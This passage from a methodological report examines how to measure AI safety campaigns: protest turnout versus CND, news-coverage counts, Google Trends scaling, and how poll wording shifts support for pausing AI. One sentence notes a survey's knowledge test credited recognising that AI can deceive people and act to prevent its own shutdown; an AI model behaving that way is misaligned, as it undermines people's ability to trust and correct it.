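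Later evidence has weakened the rule even for revolutions. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) describes it as a tendency. She reports that an uprising in Bahrain failed although more than 6% of the population had joined it, and that most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. The New European also cites Hong Kong, where two million of about seven million people protested without winning democracy.

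It is also uncertain how far high turnout causes success. A movement that is already winning attracts people who were afraid to join earlier, so high turnout may partly result from approaching success. Convergence argues that high turnout is a by-product of good organising at the right moment, citing the First Intifada, the Palestinian uprising against Israeli occupation. Chenoweth and Stephan put its participation in 1990 at 3.45% and classed it as a failure. Another 2,000 people, enough to reach 3.5%, seem unlikely to have changed the result. It is also unknown whether the pattern would hold once organisers start aiming for 3.5%.

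### Far behind, or waiting for a decisive event?

AI safety groups draw far smaller crowds than the early anti-nuclear and climate movements did at the same age. Phones and the internet have made marches much easier to publicise than they were in 1958, which should have narrowed the gap. Crowd size doesn't measure all of what AI groups do, since ControlAI concentrates on briefing lawmakers, but PauseAI has made protest central to its work.

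An organiser could reply that the older movements also grew quickly only after events outside their control, and that AI has not yet had its equivalent of the missile deployments. CND in the 1970s is the best precedent. A projection made in 1978 would have put its membership at two or three thousand for another decade, but it grew twentyfold. Unlike PauseAI, however, CND could draw on an earlier wave of activism, which had left it with a famous symbol, allies in the Labour Party and a generation of people who had marched to Aldermaston when they were young.

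Frightening events don't always help a movement grow, as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) found after the Cuban missile crisis. NATO's decision to deploy missiles was unusually useful to campaigners because it gave them almost four years before the missiles arrived and known bases where they could protest. A chatbot release or a researcher's warning doesn't give AI safety campaigners a similar lead time or an obvious place to protest.

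Any small group, even one that will soon disappear, can claim to be waiting for its decisive event, so the claim is useful only if it leads to a prediction that could fail. The obvious candidate is Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. CND gathered more than 80,000 people ten months after NATO's decision, equivalent to about 100,000 in today's Britain. If September 2026 was a similar turning point, an AI march in London should draw roughly 100,000 people by the summer of 2027. A march of 5,000 would be rapid growth by PauseAI's standards, but only one-twentieth of CND's equivalent turnout.

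## Measuring news coverage and online attention

Large marches happen only a few times a year, but news outlets publish every day, so researchers can track a campaign's coverage from week to week without relying on organisers for the figures. Campaigns usually report their coverage as a list of outlets. The Future of Life Institute, for example, told subscribers that its 2025 statement had received "worldwide coverage", and named the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, The Guardian and The Washington Post. Such a list doesn't show whether coverage is growing or favourable.

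### Coverage of a campaign, its message and AI

Coverage of PauseAI is different from coverage of its message, which includes any story in which someone calls for a halt to advanced AI. In December 2026 the OECD's *AIM*, an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news, picked up a warning by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic. He said that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction within years, and urged a moratorium on training advanced systems. A search for "PauseAI" would miss that story unless it also mentioned the group. The attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home brought PauseAI publicity because of the suspect's posts on its chat server, but did little to spread its argument.

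Most AI news is not about campaigns or their demands, so a researcher needs three separate searches, one for the names of groups, one for demands such as a pause or a ban, and one for AI in general.

### Building the count

The first step in measuring news coverage is to choose a database. Commercial newspaper archives such as Factiva hold the full text of many articles but charge for access. Media Cloud is an open archive of online news, arranged by country and outlet, and GDELT is an open index of news from around the world. GDELT is so broad that searches return a lot of unwanted material. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) searched GDELT for 41 AI-related terms and found 1,218,058 articles from 21,383 outlets, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Keeping only national news outlets, partly to exclude corporate and technical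 blogs, left 235,636 articles.

Archives also have gaps, and when an outlet drops out of an archive, its coverage of AI appears to stop. *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (2026), a study of how news outlets in different countries follow one another, used an outlet only if Media Cloud had its stories for at least 80% of weeks. Media Cloud's collection for Bangladesh lacked the leading English-language dailies, so the study took the figures for those newspapers from GDELT.

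The choice of outlets matters more for some subjects than for others. Atkinson, Lovett and Baumgartner ran 90 keyword searches across 12 American news sources, with data going back to 1980, and identified when the sources do and don't share a single national agenda. Plotting each outlet separately is a simple way to check whether one newspaper accounts for a trend.

Search terms need testing because short ones match too many irrelevant articles. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) searched 12 outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. A language model then listed the three main topics of each article, and AI was among them in only 8,924, fewer than one in five. "Pause AI" has a similar problem, since it also matches sentences about companies that pause AI spending. Reading a hundred of the results gives an estimate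 of how many are irrelevant. A second sample, from a broader search, is needed to find what the first search missed.

The next problem is syndication. If 40 local papers print the same Associated Press report on an open letter, a simple count records 40 stories. Media Cloud's *Tech Brief* explains that its software compares web addresses only within a single outlet, so it won't merge copies that appear in different papers. Removing those copies requires comparing texts across outlets. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an alternative in which all articles about the same happening are grouped into a single event. The full count is better for estimating reach, since each copy can reach new readers, while the count without copies is better for judging how many newsrooms chose to report on the campaign themselves.

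### When the count rises and the share falls

Suppose a researcher has removed the copies and counted two months of news:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Stories mentioning a pause | 20 | 30 |
| All AI stories | 200 | 600 |
| Share of AI stories | 10% | 5% |
| All news stories | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of all news | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Coverage of a pause rose by half in the second month while its share of AI coverage halved, so the campaign and its critics can each cite an accurate figure. Someone who reads a fixed number of articles a day is more likely to come across the idea than in the first month, but it makes up less of what people read about AI. A report should give the number of articles about a pause, the number about AI, and the share.

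According to the OECD, media coverage of AI incidents has been increasing but has fallen as a share of all AI news.

Any share of AI coverage is now a share of a very large total. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, used Media Cloud to search more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026. About 10% of all stories mentioned AI, compared with about 2% for climate change. These figures include passing mentions. If the proportion of AI-mentioning stories that were mainly about AI were the same as in Piper and Pearman's sample, AI would be a main topic of only about 2% of all stories.

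### Coding tone and sources

Software can find stories, but people have to interpret them. Usually, two people read the same sample independently, following written rules, then compare their answers. The percentage of answers that match is a poor test when the thing they are looking for is rare. Suppose each coder marks 10 stories out of 100 as mentioning extinction, but only five are the same stories. They agree on 90% of the sample, mostly because neither marked 85 of the stories. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, would be only about 0.45. Allaham and a colleague's coding of 1,060 reported harms reached 0.97.

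Researchers now often have a language model code the rest of the articles, which adds further errors. When Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's coding with their human coding, they found that it had put 14.6% of the harms into plainly wrong categories.

Measuring a campaign's effect on the tone of AI coverage also requires a baseline, because other coverage may be just as negative. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. However, 41% of North American articles that were not mainly about AI were also negative. North American AI stories were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, but this gap shrank to five points after adjusting for the general difference in tone. Much of the caution therefore seems to reflect the general tone of North American journalism.

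Coders can record the employer of each person quoted and whether that person appears in the headline or the last paragraph. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 British study in which a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nearly 60% of the articles in that study were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Repeating the study with campaigners as a separate category would show whether their share of sources has grown, but not whose place they took or whether they would have been quoted anyway.

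### How often extinction risk appears

The most useful figure comes from Allaham and colleagues, who found existential risks in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI. Those roughly 1,180 articles are 2.8% of the 42,853 AI articles whose text they could obtain. Their category also includes loss of control and AI-driven war, so extinction itself must be rarer. GPT-4o may have overlooked some cases, but even if it missed three in ten, the share would be only about 4%. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading nearly three-quarters of the articles they had selected, and outlets that charge readers may cover the subject differently.

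Among articles reporting harms, existential risks appeared in 9.1% of those from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. Economic risks appeared in about 25%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage of nearly every type of risk varied across the six countries it compared, so a global average is a poor guide to what British or American readers see.

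News about AI became more alarming after the release of ChatGPT, but not necessarily because it discussed extinction more. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) sorted sentences about AI from before and after the release by the kind of situation their words describe, and found that warnings made up a much larger share afterwards. Unexplained references to "AI risks", which could refer to many kinds of harm, also became more common. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found a modest rise in articles about long-term risks and a larger rise in articles about short-term risks, but most articles made no central argument about risk.

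Calls for a pause are harder to quantify. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines 57 interviews with an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It identifies whether to slow down or speed up AI as a central part of one of the three main debates about the technology. This shows that the question is important, but not how often reporters mention it.

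These samples also end in 2024 or earlier, so they miss the 2025 statement on superintelligence, the large marches of 2026 and the resignation of Jacob Coxon. Simon's count runs to June 2026 but does not separate coverage of extinction from other AI news.

The same method works on Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, and on the Congressional Record in the United States. Counting how many different members raise the subject each year would be more informative than counting mentions, because one speaker can use a word twenty times and the total would mostly reflect when debates were scheduled. Parliament, for example, held three debates on AI safety and superintelligence in December 2025 and January 2026.

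### What Google Trends measures

Google Trends measures a term's share of all searches in a given place and period, not how many people searched for it. It scales the results so that the highest point on the graph is 100. A value of 50 means half the peak share, and zero means too few searches to register. The number of searches can therefore rise while the index falls.

The rescaling also makes a graph depend heavily on its largest spike. Suppose searches for "AI extinction" change as follows:

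| | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per million | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 200 |
| Index, January to April | 40 | 80 | 60 | 100 | – |
| Index, January to May | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 100 |

On a graph of the four months ending in April, interest more than doubles. If May is added, the same four months appear as an almost flat line near zero, even though interest in those months is unchanged. A researcher can recover the detail by plotting them separately.

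Adding a more popular search term to a chart can make earlier interest in a topic look small. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) plots worldwide searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for that term alone grew unevenly from a very low base, with a peak when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023 and little response to the Bletchley Park summit that November. The paper then adds "AI suicide", which people searched for after news of deaths linked to chatbots, and those searches far exceed the earlier ones for "AI extinction".

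They conclude that warnings of extinction have failed to engage the public, and that campaigns should talk about everyday harms. The comparison is good evidence that the suicides prompted many more searches, but weaker evidence about engagement, because someone worried about extinction might search for "superintelligence" or the name of a book. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose in August 2025, when the suicides were in the news, which fits their argument better. But those searches look close to zero before then partly because the graph is scaled to a much larger spike.

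### The audiences of a book and a film

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* records it at number seven on The New York Times's combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number eight for hardcover nonfiction. A bestseller list ranks a book against others on sale that week, so these positions don't show how many people read it. One commenter noticed that the book had few Amazon reviews and wondered what its ranking meant. Another thought bookshops pay attention to the list, in which case a high position could lead to more sales.

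Copies sold would be an imperfect measure of how many people read Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On publication day their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered to support reading groups, possibly with copies of the book (*"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!*, 2025). The book's website lists 14 outlets that mentioned it, including the BBC and Steve Bannon's *War Room*. These outlets probably reached many more people than the book did, but someone who heard one interview would not have heard the whole argument.

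*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary about the dangers and promise of AI, has better figures. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* puts its American box office at $1,271,825 over two weeks in 786 cinemas, from 27 March 2026. About half of that came from the opening weekend, and takings fell by 61% the next weekend. At an assumed $12 a ticket, roughly 106,000 people saw it in cinemas, far fewer than the 1.8 million views of the SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored. But the film lasts 104 minutes, so its audience may have watched for 11 million minutes in total, about a third of the total estimated for Robert Miles's YouTube channel over ten years. These figures leave out people who watched the film at home, where it has been available since 14 April.

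The Center for Humane Technology's *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday* predicted that the film would give people the clarity to act on AI. Apparently no one has published a survey of whether it changed viewers' minds. *AI X-risk in the News* asked people to rate their concern about existential risk from AI from 0 to 10 before and after they saw a news item, a method that would also suit the film and the book. A follow-up some weeks later would show whether any change lasted. However, people who buy a ticket or a book on this subject are likely to be unusually interested in it, so the results might not apply to anyone else.

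### Coverage as an early effect

News coverage is a reasonable place to look for a campaign's first effects because it can change within days, while laws take years. Allaham and colleagues point out that news matters especially for new technologies, which most people have little experience with. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the nuclear war drama *The Day After* (1983) and the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) as films that made the public care more about an issue. Stories about a campaign's own event, such as the 2025 statement, are also fairly easy to attribute to the campaign because they could not have been written without the event.

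Some groups treat coverage as a goal. The Existential Risk Observatory aimed to increase the number of articles about existential risk in major Dutch outlets by 25%, and reported that it had succeeded. Its review of 2021 mentions seven articles in national print media. At that scale, one extra article is a 14% rise, so a single news event could be enough to meet the target.

Journalists may also quote campaigners because of an event the campaigners did not cause. Suppose two of 100 AI stories quote a campaigner in a quiet week. An AI system then fails badly, and 12 of the next week's 400 stories quote a campaigner, a sixfold increase. If the reporters would otherwise have quoted a professor who gave the same warning, the campaign has had no effect on coverage of its message. But if they would otherwise have quoted only the company, all 12 stories contain a warning because a campaigner was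 available to give it.

Coders can narrow this down by recording what prompted each story, such as a protest, a company announcement or an accident. They would then list stories prompted by Coxon's resignation separately from those prompted by the protests that followed. Databases of AI incidents can help date the outside events, but they are not entirely independent of the campaigns. The OECD's monitor classed Tallinn's call for a moratorium as an AI hazard, so using its totals to adjust for the news would also remove some of the coverage researchers wanted to measure.

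## How the wording of poll questions changes support for a pause

Measured support for a pause in AI development depends heavily on how the poll question is worded. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University offered Americans four options for the pace of AI development; 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose to slow down (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A year earlier, about two-thirds of respondents supported a pause in each of two polls that did not make them choose between pausing and slowing.

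Opinion may have changed during that year, but the results could differ even if it hadn't, because someone who prefers a pause to carrying on as before may choose slowing down when a pollster offers it. Whether most people want to pause AI therefore depends on how the question is asked. Most Americans accept a pause when asked about it separately, but fewer than a third pick it as their first choice.

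### Regulate, slow, pause or prohibit

Support usually falls as the proposed action becomes more drastic. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on a survey that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) commissioned in autumn 2025, in which people rated several approaches separately. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support and an immediate pause until safety is proven had 64%, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a collection of polls compiled by a group that wants tougher rules. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% of people supported both.

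The survey also separated permanent bans from conditional ones. For AI far beyond the best human performance, 64% thought developers should either never build it or wait for confirmation that it is safe and controllable, but only 30% chose "never".

Other polls have asked about slowing AI development. In an August 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), 72% of voters preferred slower development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

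Headlines can describe a different action from the one poll respondents supported. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. A careful approach may well be slower, but that is an inference. An opinion about pace also doesn't show which policy people support. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% hold this view, but some of them may want a law while others only want companies to show restraint.

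Support can also depend on who people think would carry out the policy. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled Americans in April 2023, Democrats supported a federal agency to regulate AI more than Republicans did, but the parties did not differ on a pause. Rethink Priorities suggested that some people may have imagined companies pausing voluntarily.

### Which AI, and until when

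A pause on all AI would affect tools that people already use, while a pause on superintelligence might seem to take nothing away from them. In *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, Verasight asked about systems that can outperform humans at most tasks. Someone who thought such systems were decades away could support the pause without expecting to lose ChatGPT.

The way a poll describes AI may affect answers even more. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI. Monmouth University had found only 9% a few months earlier, after describing AI as "computers that can think for themselves". Monmouth also offered fewer answer options, so the description may not explain the whole gap.

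Putting a condition on when a pause would end makes it easier to support, because people can imagine different end dates. The pause in Verasight's question would last "until stronger regulations are in place". Someone who expects such regulations next year and someone who expects none for decades can both say yes, though they are agreeing to pauses of very different lengths.

Two polls from 2026 show how hard it is to isolate the effect of adding a condition to a poll question. In February, 69% of likely voters agreed with the Future of Life Institute that superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligence in a poll that autumn. The second question apparently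 had no condition, but the polls also differed in answer format, population and date, so the 11-point gap is not evidence that support fell.

The table compares the main American polls.

| Date | Sponsor | Sample | Main wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Pause some AI research; leaders' views on both sides | 51% support, 25% oppose, 20% neutral |
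| August 2023 | AI Policy Institute | Voters | Slow down development | 72% prefer this |
| July to August 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 adults | "Temporary pause" until stronger regulations | 67% support, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| September to October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | "Immediate pause" until safety is proven | 64% support |
| December 2025 | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | Careful approach, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
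| February 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters | Humans in charge with strong safeguards, or fast progress without heavy rules | 80% to 10% |
| February 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Same voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| September 2026 | CBS News | Americans | Slow or stop development | Slow, but not stop |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety evaluated, 47% slow down |
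| Late September 2026, published in October | Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |

### Middle options and "not sure"

A question with only two answers forces people without a firm view to pick a side. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted speed, even if that led to mistakes. These figures add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as undecided or satisfied with the current pace.

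Two polls asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, but only one reports a "not sure" share. In the September 2026 poll that Labow described, 64% said too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that 27% said about right and 8% too slow. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported 63% too fast, 19% about right, 2% too slow and 16% not sure. The "not sure" option seems to have drawn people mainly from "about right" and "too slow", although the polls were seven months apart.

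Leaving out undecided people can make a majority look larger. In Pew's poll, 63% of all respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. Among the 84% who gave an opinion, the share was 75%. Either figure is accurate only if the report clearly states whom it covers. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that as many as a fifth of people, or slightly more, choose "not sure" on some AI questions.

### Agreement, order and sponsors

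Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. In it, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch, 84% that Congress should ensure that someone addresses the risk of losing control, and 82% that companies should have to demonstrate control before they build AI smarter than humans. The institute emphasises how little support varied across the three statements. That could reflect genuine consensus, but agreement bias would produce the same pattern.

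Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey contains clearer evidence that some people endorse conflicting approaches. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the group's most popular approach. At least 52% must therefore have supported each, so some people endorsed both. However, agreement with FLI's single statements in February 2026 ranged from 69% for the prohibition on superintelligence to 85%, so people were evidently paying some attention to what each statement proposed.

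A pollster can check for agreement bias by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 82% of one half agree that companies must demonstrate control before building smarter-than-human AI, and 65% of the other half disagree that companies should be free to build it without demonstrating control. Averaging the two gives about 74%, a better estimate of support than 82%.

Respondents who must choose between two statements can't agree with both, but the pairs can be unfair. FLI's first option combined human control with protecting children, privacy and personal relationships, preventing concentrated power, and holding companies accountable. The alternative was fast progress with few rules. A parent might choose the first option because of its protections for children, so the 80% result is weak evidence of support for a pause.

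An earlier question can affect the answer to a later one. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) first asks whether AI could help make biological or nuclear weapons, or blackmail users. It then asks whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. Someone who has just thought about nuclear weapons may answer differently from someone who has just thought about medical research. FLI's 2025 survey asks people to judge long lists of benefits and risks, which could have raised or lowered support for the policies it asks about later.

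The order of answers matters too. Pew Research Center randomized whether "more excited than concerned" or "more concerned than excited" came first, so that neither answer always benefited from its position (*Survey question wording and topline*, 2023).

Sponsors choose a poll's subject and wording, and may decide which results to publish. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a poll on AI and copyright commissioned by a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work AI threatens. The answers may be sound, but the poll covered issues that matter to its sponsor.

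Campaign funding can't explain all the majorities. In a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of respondents thought government had done too little to regulate AI. Verasight's self-funded poll found slightly more support for a pause than FLI's did.

### Tests that change only the wording

The best way to measure a wording effect is a split-sample test, in which a pollster randomly assigns people in the same survey to different versions of a question. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after mentioning an open letter signed by "More than 1,000 technology leaders", and 69% supported the pause. Critics thought the introduction favoured the pause because it mentioned no opponents.

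YouGov then tested three versions later that month:

- With no introduction, 58% supported a pause.
- With the introduction about the letter, 61% did.
- With arguments from both sides, 60% did.

Mentioning the letter therefore made little difference to support. The earlier poll had found 69% support with the same supportive introduction, so support varied more between the two polls than among the three wordings.

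Rethink Priorities found only 51% support for a pause in April 2023, after telling respondents that "some" technology leaders supported one and others opposed it. It suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure. YouGov's test makes that explanation less convincing, because support was still 60% in YouGov's balanced version. Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, but this can explain only part of the difference, because 24% of its respondents were neutral or did not know, compared with about 19% who took neither side in YouGov's balanced version. The two organisations also used different samples.

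Detecting small wording effects requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 58% and 61% at the usual 5% significance level, a pollster needs about 4,200 people per version. An eight-point difference would require about 600 per version. A typical national poll of 1,000 people, split in half, could therefore fail to detect a modest wording effect.

Changing the name of the technology may matter less than describing it. In an early American survey of 2,000 people, researchers randomly used "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" in a statement about careful management. *Appendix C* reports that the choice of term made no difference. None of these tests compared the actions that campaigners and their opponents disagree about. A more useful experiment would randomly assign people to questions about regulating, slowing, pausing or prohibiting the same kind of AI, with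 the same stated condition and answer options.

### How firmly people hold these views

Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that people may give pollsters "pseudo-opinions", which they form only after hearing the question. In the same poll that found majority support for a pause, 72% said they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all, and 4% named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

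In February 2026, FLI weighted poll respondents by their performance on attention checks, including questions about fictional politicians and policies, to reduce the influence of careless answers. Asking the same people again a month later would be another useful check, because if many switched sides without any major news, a single poll would make their views look more settled than they were.

In FLI's 2025 survey, people who scored highly on a test of what AI can do were more likely to support stronger regulation. This is some evidence that support for strict rules isn't limited to uninformed people. However, the test gave credit for recognising that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, which would help produce a link between knowledge and concern. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development.

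### Naming the costs

Campaigners argue that polls find majorities for restraint across many wordings and sponsors, even when a question mentions a cost. Public Citizen cites a Gallup poll in which 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* found that a majority of voters would choose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI. These results are strong evidence of support for regulation but weaker evidence of support for a pause, because none of these questions asked whether respondents would accept a cost to stop development.

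Sceptics reply that support is shallow and will shrink when people consider what they would give up. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, told TIME in 2024 that voters did not see stopping AI as an option and wanted "some third way" between halting it and giving companies free rein. Quinnipiac's later result fits his interpretation. Adding an option to slow down seems to reduce support for a pause much more than mentioning experts does.

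Campaigners for a pause may find it easy to overcome the objection that China would get ahead. The Pew Research Center found in 2026 that only 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. In FLI's 2025 survey, 60% thought competition with other countries was a good reason to build expert-level AI, but 83% thought curing diseases was. A question about delaying medical treatments would therefore test support for a pause harder than one about losing to China.

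Pollsters could randomly assign people to different versions of a question about a pause. One version would mention no drawbacks, and the others would each mention one, such as slower medical research, lower economic growth or a Chinese lead. Other versions should mention the possible risks of continuing, such as losing control of AI. Otherwise, the test would measure only how much one-sided warnings about a pause reduce support for it. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which describes an early survey experiment, similarly concludes that communicating the dangers of an arms race requires explaining policy trade-offs.

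### Would it change a vote?

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Asking whether AI is important measures salience poorly, because people can call every issue important. About eight in ten adults said in an AP-NORC poll that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and nearly as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers. Pollsters could measure salience better by asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, or to rank AI against prices, healthcare and immigration.

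The link to voting is weaker still. Public Citizen cites a January 2024 AIPI poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI because its risks were so large, but real candidates also have parties and policies on other issues. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, so even a worried voter may see little reason to switch parties. Reagan, who opposed the nuclear freeze, was re-elected even though most Americans supported it.

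An experiment can make the question more like the choice voters face in an election. Suppose researchers show voters pairs of imaginary candidates and randomly vary each candidate's party, tax policy, healthcare policy and position on AI. If candidates who support a pause win 52% of their contests against candidates who oppose one, the position gives them a four-point lead, averaged over the candidates' parties and other policies. The researchers could then compare that lead with the effects of the other policies, and check whether any voters would cross party lines for a pause.

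## How opinion has moved in the United States and Britain

The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. It therefore changed little between 2023 and 2026 but rose sharply in the last year of that period. Both comparisons are valid because Gallup kept the question's wording, the population and the method the same, which is necessary for showing a trend. American polls about pausing or prohibiting advanced AI have found between 30% and 69% support, depending largely on the question, so comparing two polls that asked different questions doesn't show how opinion has changed.

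### How large a change has to be

Two polls with the same question will give slightly different results even if nobody changes their mind, because each reaches different people. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference between them is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2)

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of respondents who gave the answer in each poll, and n1 and n2 are the numbers of respondents. Suppose both polls have 1,000 respondents and support is near 60%. Each fraction is then 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00024. They add up to 0.00048, whose square root is about 0.022, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.043. A change of less than about 4 points may therefore be noise, even though each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points.

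Real polls are less precise than this because pollsters weight the answers to make the sample match the population. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.67, which means weighting makes the variance 1.67 times as large as in a simple random sample. With the same design effect, the margin in the example would grow from 4.3 points to about 5.5.

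The centre asked about 1,300 Americans the same questions in February–March and June–July 2026. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 11.8 points, from 49% to 61%, with a 95% interval of 6.9 to 16.6 points. The share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, but the interval ran from −2.1 to +7.2, so it may not have risen.

Interviewing the same people twice gives a more precise estimate because it removes differences between the two samples. Among the 1,241 people who took part both times, the interval for data centres narrowed to between 9.0 and 16.1 points.

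Subgroups have much wider margins of error. Among adults under 30, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 53% to 47%. Each wave included only a little over 200 people of that age, so the margin of error was about 12 points and the fall could easily be due to chance.

### American readings since 2023

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI improved for two years before worsening in 2026. The eight-point rise in the share of people who see more harm than good in AI is too large to be noise in a 2026 sample of 3,270. Opinion shifted most among adults under 30, for whom the share was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

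Answers to YouGov's question about extinction followed a similar course, at least until the middle of 2025. In April 2023, YouGov found in a sample of 20,810 that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. The figure was 43% that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* put it at 36% in late 2024, based on a survey of 1,110 adults that used the same wording and was probably part of the same series. YouGov (2025) reported that concern then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If March's was the same, the margin of error for the difference was about 5.7 points, just under the 6-point rise.

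Quinnipiac's series starts in April 2025, when opinion in the other two series was near its lowest. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% that month to 55% in March 2026, according to the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%, and the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the rise may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion, although these shares don't show how individuals' views changed.

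The longest series shows the least recent movement. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks the share of people who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share rose steeply up to 2023 but has since stayed between 50% and 52%. More than a third of respondents choose "equally concerned and excited", and they can become considerably more worried without changing their answer.

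| Repeated question | Readings |
|---|---|
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
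| YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025) |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI's impact on the country will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |

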